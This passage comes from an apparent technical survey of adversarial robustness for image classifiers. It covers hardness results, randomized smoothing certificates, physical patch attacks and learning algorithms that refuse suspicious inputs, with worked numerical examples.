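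A basic version uses a random string s and a function F that labels each string. The input is s encoded with an error-correcting code, followed by the label F(s) as one extra bit. The code lets a classifier recover s even after an attacker has changed many coordinates. The extra bit makes ordinary classification trivial, but an attacker can erase it by changing one coordinate, and the classifier then has to compute F(s) from s.

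If F is too hard to compute on typical strings, a robust classifier exists but takes too much computation to run. If F is easy to compute with a secret key but looks random without one, an efficient robust classifier exists, but no efficient learner can find it from examples. Functions of this second kind exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most modern cryptography also depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

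Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that any task on which robust learning is hard in this way yields a cryptographic tool such as a one-way function. Researchers would therefore get either a robust classifier or new cryptography, which is the "win-win" of the paper's title.

Classifying photographs does not much resemble these tasks. In both constructions, the designer takes a problem that is already hard and adds a fragile copy of the answer. The fragile copy does resemble the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in CIFAR-10, but the robust pattern in a photograph, such as the shape of a dog, is not encrypted. People recognize most attacked images almost instantly, so robust classification of photographs is probably not too hard to compute. Learning to do it from examples could still be hard, since human vision is a product of evolution as well as learning.

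### Fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many weights

A robust classifier might also need a larger network than an accurate one does. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a result of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It concerns the quantity that Szegedy and colleagues had bounded for AlexNet, the most by which a function can stretch any change to its input. This is called the Lipschitz constant, L. Suppose that the labels contain some noise that no function of x could predict, and that a network with p weights fits n training examples more closely than this noise should allow. If the inputs have length about 1 and a concentrated distribution, then, apart from constants and logarithms,

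L ≥ √(nD/p).

The reason is again concentration. A fixed function with a small L has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it matches the noise in one example's label with a probability of only about e^(−D/L²). The probability that it matches the noise in all n independent examples is about e^(−nD/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to fit all the noise only if p is at least nD/L².

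For MNIST, nD is 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million.

| Weights | Lower bound on L | Guaranteed protection for a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | at most 0.036 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | at most 0.15 |
| 47 million | 1 | at most 1 |

The last column gives 1/L, the largest ℓ2 change for which L alone guarantees that the score stays above zero. About 60,000 weights can be enough to fit 60,000 labels, but fitting them smoothly takes D times as many. For real images, the pixel count probably overstates D, since neighbouring pixels are similar. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MNIST, where the smallest networks could learn the digits but not robustly.

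The law applies only to networks that fit the noise, as Nakkiran's network did on the black and white images. A network that stops training earlier may avoid the law's constraint altogether. A large L also doesn't prove that a network is fragile, because the steepest part of the function may be far from any real image. Shalizi raised this objection to the AlexNet bounds.

### From smoothness to errors on new images

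Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalization, meaning whether a low robust loss on the training set carries over to new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up this question for the squared loss. Let σ² be the average variance of the noise in the labels. They first show that

(robust test loss) − (robust training loss) ≥ σ² − (√(clean training loss) + Lε)²,

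where ε limits the ℓ2 norm of the change. With σ² = 0.1, a clean training loss of zero and Lε = 0.1, the difference is at least 0.09. Most of this has nothing to do with an attacker. No function can predict the noise in new labels, so the test loss is at least σ², while a smooth function that has memorized the training labels has a low robust loss on them. Once Lε reaches about 0.32, the bound drops to zero.

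Training and test loss can differ greatly only if the class of functions is rich, which for smooth functions requires a large L. More and colleagues use this to connect robust generalization to a version of the law that Wu and colleagues proved in 2023 without assuming concentration. In that version, L must be at least of order n^(1/D), regardless of the number of weights. For MNIST, n^(1/D) is 60,000^(1/784), or 1.014, so the bound barely grows with the amount of data.

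The paper proves a different bound for functions with a low robust loss. This bound depends on ε and on how low that loss is, and making it depend on the number of weights too requires assuming concentration again. It is informative only if the network overfits the noise by more than a multiple of n^(−1/D). For MNIST, n^(−1/D) is 0.986, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 10^784 examples. The paper therefore establishes a mathematical connection, but its bounds do not explain robust overfitting in image classifiers.

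Hanneke and Shaeiri also suggest that a vote among many RERM classifiers is, in a sense, one very large model, so bagging and extra weights may provide similar capacity for robust generalization. They do not prove a formal equivalence.

### Which of these limits could apply to photographs?

The concentration theorems imply that a classifier with even a small error rate can't be robust on data that resemble high-dimensional noise. The measurements on CIFAR-10 allow for much better classifiers than the present ones, but they don't show that anyone can train one.

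If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the computational results rule out a general method that efficiently finds a robust classifier whenever one exists. In the most extreme constructions, no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing under attack. CIFAR-10 is not such a task, because the record network does far better than guessing. It could still have a milder form of the problem, in which some robust patterns are easy to learn and the rest are hidden from efficient learners. Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that further progress will take an enormous amount of computing, which would be consistent with this milder problem but also with an inefficient training method.

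The law of robustness rules out small networks that fit noisy labels smoothly on concentrated data. It does not rule out robust small networks that ignore the noise or are smooth only near real images. A certificate for a single input needs only smoothness near real images.

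## Randomized smoothing: a certificate for each input

Averaging a classifier's answers over random noise makes them change gradually as the input changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses this to build a certificate that works for a network of any size or design. The method adds normally distributed noise to many copies of the input, runs a base classifier f on each copy and returns the most common label. It resembles the local vote that Ashtiani and colleagues use in their PAC learner, but here the vote count also gives a safe distance for that input. Two earlier papers had proved weaker guarantees for the same method, and one of them produced the first certified ImageNet classifier.

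### The radius and why it holds

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. Suppose that f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then no change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the most probable label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is about 1.16.

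Suppose the attacker adds a change r, so that the noisy copies form a cloud around x + r. We know only that f answers A on at least 99% of the cloud around x, so the worst case is the classifier that meets this condition and answers A as rarely as possible on the new cloud. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on telling two distributions apart, shows that this classifier answers A where the new cloud's density, divided by the old cloud's, is below some cutoff. For two normal clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of r. The region where the classifier answers A is therefore a half-space with a flat boundary at right angles to r.

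That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the cloud towards it leaves A with a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖r‖₂/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable is below z standard deviations. In the example, A keeps at least 90.8% of the votes after a change of length 0.5 and 62.8% after a change of length 1. At a length of 1.16 its guaranteed share falls to 50%. By the same argument, another label can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖r‖₂/σ), and R is the length at which the two shares meet.

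No formula that uses only σ, p_A and p_B can certify a larger radius, because the half-space classifier fails just beyond R. A particular classifier may still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, σ = 1, and f outputs "−" between −0.67 and 0.67 and "+" everywhere else. At x = 0, 50.3% of the noisy copies get the label "+", which certifies a radius of only 0.007. But moving x away from 0 makes "−" less frequent, so no change to x alters the vote.

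### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as their candidate for A. They then classify 100,000 new copies and use the count to calculate a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability 1 − δ, where δ = 0.001. They need new copies because the copies used to choose the label would tend to overstate its share. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the lower bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains.

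If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree and σ = 0.5, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the certified radius is 1.145. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the radius is only about 0.99. Even if all 100,000 agree, the lower bound is δ^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. A million copies would raise this maximum only to 4.35σ. Certifying large radii therefore requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

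For any given image, the random noise used in certification produces a wrong certificate with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.001, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average among 10,000 test images. Cohen and colleagues correct for these errors. If a classifier correctly labels and certifies 43% of test images, their correction lowers this certified accuracy to 42.8%, with 99% confidence.

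A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a vote among 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and was right on 65% of images. It abstained on 12% because the top label's lead was not statistically clear. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%. An attacker can exploit these abstentions because the theorem covers only the vote over infinitely many copies. A change just inside the certified radius may bring the top two labels close to 50% each, and the sampled vote then usually abstains.

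### Certified accuracy since 2019

Ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on images with added noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser, which worked much better.

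They ran only one step of the diffusion model. The usual many-step process gives sharper pictures, but it adds fresh noise at each step and fills in details that may belong to another class. Training on many noise levels helped. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier was right 60.1% of the time when the images were first cleaned by a denoiser trained only on that level, and 72.3% of the time when they were cleaned by a standard diffusion model, which is trained on many levels.

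The table shows certified accuracy, with accuracy on clean images in brackets. The 2022 CIFAR-10 figures are for a classifier that Carlini and colleagues also fine-tuned on denoised images.

| Data set and ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best other method by 2022 | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 57.0% (68.0%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 44.6% (57.0%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
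| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 30.4% (49.8%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 23.4% (49.8%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% (77%) | 74.9% (84.3%) | 79.3% (91.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% (66%) | 63.4% (80.1%) | 65.5% (91.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% (66%) | 39.8% (56.1%) | 35.5% (81.5%) |

The diffusion method is better at small radii and worse at large ones, where the denoiser has to fill in too much of the image. The 2019 ImageNet figures come from a sample of 500 images and the 2022 figures from a sample of 1,000, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little.

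These radii are small for a photograph. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and an ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by a third of a brightness step. The noise used to certify this radius has σ = 0.25 and typically moves each coordinate by about 64 steps.

Each figure in the table also uses the noise level that suits its radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a column. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level separately for each image. An attacker might then change the noise level by altering the image, so a second smoothed classifier chooses the level and certifies that the choice stays the same for nearby images. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. They also formalized their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking system.

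On ImageNet, their classifier had 74.0% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. In the same tests, the 2022 method with σ fixed at 0.5 reached 64.4% and 52.4% at the two smaller radii but certified nothing at 2.0. Adapting the noise let one classifier certify inputs over a wider range of radii, though its certified accuracy at the smaller radii was not the highest. In the ImageNet comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), methods with diffusion models still performed best, but the paper's own method ran 9 to 12 times faster.

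### Small changes to every pixel

Researchers usually test adversarial training against changes with an ℓ∞ limit, which ℓ2 certificates cover poorly. A change of 8/255 to each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072 = 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, the classifier of Sun and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 8.83%, while the best adversarially trained network has a measured but uncertified robust accuracy above 70% at 8/255. On ImageNet, a change of 4/255 per coordinate can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1, but the largest radius that smoothing can certify with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies is 3.81. The certificates are more useful for smaller changes. The certified accuracy of 65.5% that Carlini and colleagues obtained at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 also holds for every ℓ∞ change up to 2.3/255.

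Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for the ℓ∞ norm, any noise that works for every base classifier must have a variance proportional to D in almost all coordinates.

Their proof starts by showing that the noise must have nearly the same distribution after any permitted shift. Otherwise some base classifier could tell shifted noise from unshifted noise, and an attacker could use the shift to change its vote. An ℓ∞ limit of ε permits shifts towards the corners of a cube, with ℓ2 lengths of up to ε√D. At least D/2 shifts of nearly this length are at right angles to one another, and the noise must be wide in all of those directions. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020)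 proves a related result for a fixed amount of noise that is independent in each coordinate: the largest ℓ∞ radius shrinks like 1/√D, and normal noise is the best choice up to a constant.

For CIFAR-10 images, suppose the top label leads by 75% to 25% and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 8/255. The explicit bound of Blum and colleagues then requires noise with a root-mean-square size of at least 0.087 per coordinate, while Gaussian noise needs σ = 2.58. The theorem does not rule out another kind of noise that works at a size between these two values. It also applies only to certificates that assume nothing about the base classifier, so a method that used more information about the network could do better.

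High resolution is also less of a problem than one might infer from the theorem, because large images can be classified under more noise. Cohen and colleagues consider shrinking a large image by averaging each 2 × 2 square of pixels. Averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a classifier for the large image can use twice the σ and certify twice the ℓ2 radius. A change of the same ℓ∞ size also has twice the ℓ2 length in the large image, so the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

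*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on ℓ2 certificates equal to 5/√D times a typical length of the noise. For normal noise, that length is about σ√D, so the bound is about 5σ in any dimension D, although the 1/√D factor seems to make even ℓ2 certificates shrink as D grows.

### Computation and clean accuracy

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on a graphics processor of the time. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network.

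Clean accuracy falls as the noise increases. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used was 88.6% accurate on its own. With smoothing, its accuracy was 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.

### Certificates without sampling

Deterministic methods give certificates that have no chance of being wrong. Exact solvers either find a harmful change or prove that none exists, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact solver that could handle networks with more than about 100,000 hidden-unit outputs. Interval methods are faster because they only track the range of values each unit can take. If a pixel can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and two hidden units both copy it, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This overestimate can grow from layer to layer until the method fails to certify safe inputs. In December 2025,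 Sun and colleagues still described deterministic methods as scaling poorly.

Bounds on how far each layer can stretch a change were useless for AlexNet, but they now work for much larger networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the product of these bounds at 1 by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million weights. The LipNeXt networks for ImageNet have one to two billion, and improve certified accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 1 by up to 8% over earlier ones. Certifying an image takes a single run of the network.

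### Certificates and PAC bounds

A certificate needs no assumption about H, P or the training method, but it cannot be used to predict how many inputs will be certified. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues also holds for a network whose noisy votes are always split, although it certifies no inputs for that network. A PAC bound gives a guarantee before training begins, but only relative to the best classifier in H.

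Certificates on a test set also give a bound on robust error under P. Carlini and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 65.5% on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, correcting for these errors and for the random choice of images gives a robust accuracy of at least 63.8% at radius 0.5, with 98% confidence. The test images must be independent draws from P and must have played no part in choosing the classifier. The bound does not depend on the VC dimension, so it is informative even for networks with hundreds of millions of weights.

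A certificate can also protect a system in use, where the operator sees only the altered input z. If z has a certified radius larger than ε, the original x lies within that radius and must get the same label, so the operator knows that the attack has not changed the prediction. An attacker can still choose a z that gets no certificate.

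## Guarantees when the attacker's changes are not known in advance

Most of the theorems and certificates so far require the designer to state in advance how an attacker may change an input, usually by at most ε in some norm. Physical attacks rarely stay within such a limit. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues designed a printed patch that made an ImageNet classifier label a banana as a toaster when the patch lay beside it. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues devised black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, as Vassilev and colleagues describe. Suppose a patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of an ImageNet photograph and changes the 7,500 coordinates it covers by a root-mean-square of half the range from black to white. The ℓ2 length of the change is then 43, about ten times the largest radius that smoothing with σ = 1 can certify in practice.

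Justin Gilmer, Ryan Adams and colleagues argued in 2018 that work on defences had settled on changes with a small norm without identifying a real attacker who was limited to them. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. Small changes are still useful as a minimum test, because an attacker who can paste on a patch can usually make smaller changes too.

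The few records of real attacks support the criticism. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimization. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people wearing masks. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites similar findings that advertisers got explicit images past filters with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle.

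The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the defences that have remained effective, but says that all three reduce accuracy and require extra computation. It also cites a result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. In November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition, open for comment until December 18. Evasion is still a listed subject, but NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own.

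### Learning the perturbation set from attacks

The theorems on voting allow any perturbation set U, including one made of patches, but the learner has to know U to compute RERM. In 2021 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro gave the learner access to an attacker instead. In their simplest model, also in Montasser's thesis, the learner can submit a classifier and a training example (x, y) to a perfect attack. The attack returns some z in U(x) that the classifier gets wrong, or reports that there is none.

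The learner can then try a classifier, collect a successful attack, add the attacked input with its correct label to its data, and try again. The number of corrections it needs depends on the Littlestone dimension of H. This is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing inputs one at a time, provided some member of H labels them all correctly. If H consists of 1,024 thresholds, the adversary can keep choosing an input that splits the remaining thresholds in half, and the learner can be wrong ten times before only one threshold is left. If the threshold can be anywhere on the line, the halving never ends and the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is 1.

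Montasser showed in 2026 that bagging reduces the number of calls to the attack from exponential to polynomial in d and d*, multiplied by the Littlestone dimension. However, PGD is not a perfect attack, because it can miss harmful inputs.

### Why the learner has to refuse, and to see the test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumption about how test inputs differ from training inputs. The learner has n labelled examples from P and receives n unlabelled test inputs. An attacker who knows the training data and the trained classifier may have replaced any number of the test inputs with anything. The only restriction is that some member f of H labels all these inputs correctly, including the attacker's. A mistake is a wrong answer on the input as submitted, so it doesn't matter whether that input's true label differs from the original's.

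No learner can reliably classify every input in this setting. If the training distribution P always produces the same input, the training data contain no information about any other input. Even a classifier with an error rate of 0.1% can be wrong on an entire test set if the attacker finds one input it misclassifies and repeats it.

The option to refuse is not enough on its own. Suppose a learner must find an unknown interval on the line, where points inside the interval are labelled "+" and points outside it "−", and all 1,000 training inputs happen to be "−". A short "+" interval could lie between any two neighbouring training inputs, so a learner that refused whenever this was possible would refuse almost every fresh honest input. The learner can refuse far less by looking at the whole test batch and refusing only the inputs in gaps between neighbouring training inputs that contain more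 than 50 of the 1,000 test inputs. Honest inputs would rarely bunch like this. Training and test inputs from P are equally likely to come next along the line, so 51 test inputs in a row are about as likely as 51 heads in a row. In every other gap the learner answers "−", and since the "+" interval fits within one gap, it makes at most 50 mistakes.

### Rejectron, step by step

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension:

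1. Run ERM on the training examples to get a classifier h.
2. Among the members of H that agree with h on every training example, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If they disagree on more than a share α of the whole batch, refuse every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with h.

Suppose the training inputs 1, 2, 8 and 9 are "−", 4, 5 and 6 are "+", and α = 0.2. ERM returns the interval from 4 to 6, but the interval from 2.5 to 7.5 fits the training data equally well. The two intervals compare as follows on a batch of ten test inputs.

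| Test inputs | Interval 4 to 6 | Interval 2.5 to 7.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 8.5 | − | − | answer "−" |
| 4.5 and 5.5 | + | + | answer "+" |
| 3 | − | + | refuse |
| 6.8, 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2 | − | + | refuse |

They disagree on six of the ten inputs, so the learner refuses to classify those six. Every interval that fits the training data agrees with h on the other four, so the algorithm stops.

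Step 2 needs only an ordinary ERM solver. The learner builds an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled by h, and one copy of each remaining test input, given the opposite of h's label. Disagreeing with h on a single training example adds more errors than could be avoided on all the test inputs together, so ERM agrees with h on the training data and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible. Each round removes more than a fraction α of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/α rounds.

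### The bounds on mistakes and refusals

The bound on mistakes follows from the stopping rule. The correct classifier f agrees with h on all the training data, so step 2 could have chosen f. So when the algorithm stops, the answered inputs on which f and h disagree make up at most a fraction α of the batch. This holds with certainty for every batch.

For refusals, take the n honest test inputs as they were before the attacker changed any. Rejectron never refuses a training input, and the honest inputs come from the same distribution. If a fixed rule refuses m of these 2n inputs, the chance that all m landed in the test half is at most 2^(−m). The refused region depends on h and fewer than 1/α other classifiers, each of which can label the 2n inputs in roughly (2n)^d ways. Adding up the chances over all combinations shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of honest inputs refused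 is at most

(1/n)·( (2d/α)·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ).

The count includes every region that the algorithm could refuse, so the bound holds however the attacker chose the batch. Both rates are at most α if

α = √( (2d/n)·log₂(2n) ) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ).

With d = 10, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the balanced bound on mistakes and refusals is 7.5%. Reducing the bound on mistakes to 1% raises the bound on refusals to 56%. For linear classifiers on MNIST, with d = 785, the balanced bound is 66%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 3.6 million labelled examples and as many test inputs. For a network with d = 10 million, reaching 10% would take about 74 billion of each.

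No algorithm can do much better in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, every learner's mistake and refusal rates sum to at least a constant times √(d/n) in expectation, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. Halving this sum therefore takes four times as much data, rather than twice as much as in ordinary learning. The guarantees are weaker still when no member of H is perfect. If the best member errs on 1% of both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee that its mistake and refusal rates are both below 3.5%.

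### What the attacker can still do

The refusal bound protects only unaltered inputs. If the attacker replaces 30% of the batch, the learner in the numerical example may refuse up to 37.5% of it. Unaltered inputs account for at most 7.5% of the batch among those refusals, but the attacker can still stop the learner from answering on the 30% that were replaced. A car that meets a stop sign with stickers on it also has no batch of 60,000 signs to compare it with.

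Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade (2021) assign a fixed loss to each refusal. Their guarantee adds to the usual learning error a term equal to that loss times the share of attacked inputs. If a refusal counts as a tenth of a mistake and 30% of inputs are attacks, the added term is 0.03 per input. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, also cite a seemingly less demanding task in which the learner may only reject the whole batch. A 2026 result shows that this task is equivalent to refusing individual inputs when the guarantee must hold for every distribution, though researchers had hoped it would be easier to compute.

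Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method when the training data underrepresent a group, because the learner may treat that group's inputs as suspicious.

An experiment tested the idea on handwritten letters. The training set had 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. The attack took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 grey levels. These copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, a network trained to refuse uncertain inputs, refused 24% of this test set, hardly more than the 21% it refused of ordinary letters, and it misclassified the copies it accepted. The defence was a simplified, one-round version of a Rejectron variant that does not use labels. It trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and refused those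 that were clearly test inputs. With a suitable cutoff, it made few mistakes on the test set and refused few ordinary letters. However, thousands of near-identical copies are easy to spot, and the theorem does not cover the simplified method.

### Labelling the attacked inputs without refusing

If the learner knows U and sees the attacked batch, it can sometimes answer every input. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved this in 2022, in work that also appears in Montasser's thesis. Their learner looks for a member of H that is right on the training examples and gives each test input z the same label as every original that could have been turned into z. The true original x is one of these, so the answer at z equals the answer at x, and the attack has no effect on it. All that remains is the ordinary error on honest inputs. By the counting argument used for Rejectron, with a single classifier,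 it is at most

(d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n,

or 0.3% for d = 10, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01.

The guarantee requires H to contain a classifier that is robust at 2ε, because an attack can move x by ε and the possible originals of the perturbed input extend another ε beyond it. For CIFAR-10 at the standard attack size, that means robustness at 16/255. When the guarantee appeared, it was exponentially better in d than the known bounds for learners that do not see the test inputs. The 2026 bounds on voting are of order d/n and require robustness only at ε, so seeing the test inputs no longer improves the rate, although it still allows the learner to use one classifier instead of a vote.

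### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives and cannot wait for a batch. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty study a sequence of T inputs. Before each one, the adversary chooses whether it will be drawn from the clean distribution or replaced with an input of the adversary's own. The learner answers or refuses, then sees the correct label, which always comes from the same member of H. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but a refusal counts only on a clean input, and the learner never finds out which inputs were clean.

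Suppose first that the learner knows the clean distribution. For thresholds, the method of Blanchard and colleagues tracks the interval that could still contain the correct threshold. An interval containing a share q of clean inputs has potential 1 + βq, where the learner chooses β, here 1,000. A new input inside the interval splits it in two, and each label would leave one part. The learner refuses to label the input if both parts would keep more than three quarters of the potential. Otherwise it gives the label that would leave the larger potential.

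At q = 0.4 the potential is 401. An input that divides the interval into shares of 0.3 and 0.1 gives potentials of 301 and 101. Because 101 is below three quarters of 401, the learner answers, and a mistake cuts the potential to 101. At q = 0.0005 the potential is 1.5, and shares of 0.0003 and 0.0002 give 1.3 and 1.2. Both exceed three quarters of 1.5, so the learner refuses. The adversary can keep injecting inputs in this interval indefinitely without causing a mistake, while a clean input falls in it once in 2,000 draws on average.

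For a general class, the potential adds up terms for k = 0 to d, each equal to β^k times the probability that the remaining classifiers can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. It starts at (1 + β)^d or less and never falls below 1, and every mistake removes at least a quarter of it. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3),

and the expected number of clean refusals is at most 2T/β. With d = 10 and β = T = 60,000, that is 382 mistakes and two refusals. Goel and colleagues had considered one value of k at a time, which gave a bound proportional to d² instead of d.

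The task is harder when the learner does not know the clean distribution, because it cannot reliably estimate that distribution from a history that includes the adversary's injected inputs. For this case, the 2023 paper covered only classes of VC dimension 1 and axis-aligned rectangles. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, corrects parts of that paper's argument. In 2026 Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, with mistakes and refusals on clean inputs both growing roughly like T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced the total of the two to order √(dT).

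That is the best possible rate, by an argument that Edelman and Goel introduced in 2026 for d = 1. Suppose a million inputs are divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, and one block, chosen at random, is clean. In each block, the inputs are random draws from 1,000 new possibilities, exactly one of which is "+", and nothing seen earlier indicates which. A learner that always answers makes hundreds of mistakes over all the blocks, while one that always refuses makes no mistakes but refuses 1,000 clean inputs. Because all the blocks look alike, a learner cannot choose to answer only in the clean one.

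The constants in these bounds are large. For d = 10 and a million inputs, √(dT) is about 3,200, but the explicit bound on mistakes alone is about 21,500, or 2.2% of the inputs. The results also assume that the adversary fixes its injected inputs before the sequence begins, which an attacker who runs PGD against the current classifier does not do. Against an adversary who reacts to the learner, Blanchard and colleagues give comparable rates only for classes with additional structure. For linear classifiers, the bound contains the number of coordinates raised to the fifth power, which is about 3 × 10¹⁴ for MNIST.

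The learner in this model must also be told the correct answer afterwards, at least when it has given an answer. The motivating example is a processor that predicts which branch of a program will run and soon receives the actual result. A road-sign classifier usually gets no such correction. For a network with d equal to ten million, √(dT) is larger than T, the number of inputs, until T reaches ten million, so even the best possible rate guarantees nothing before then.
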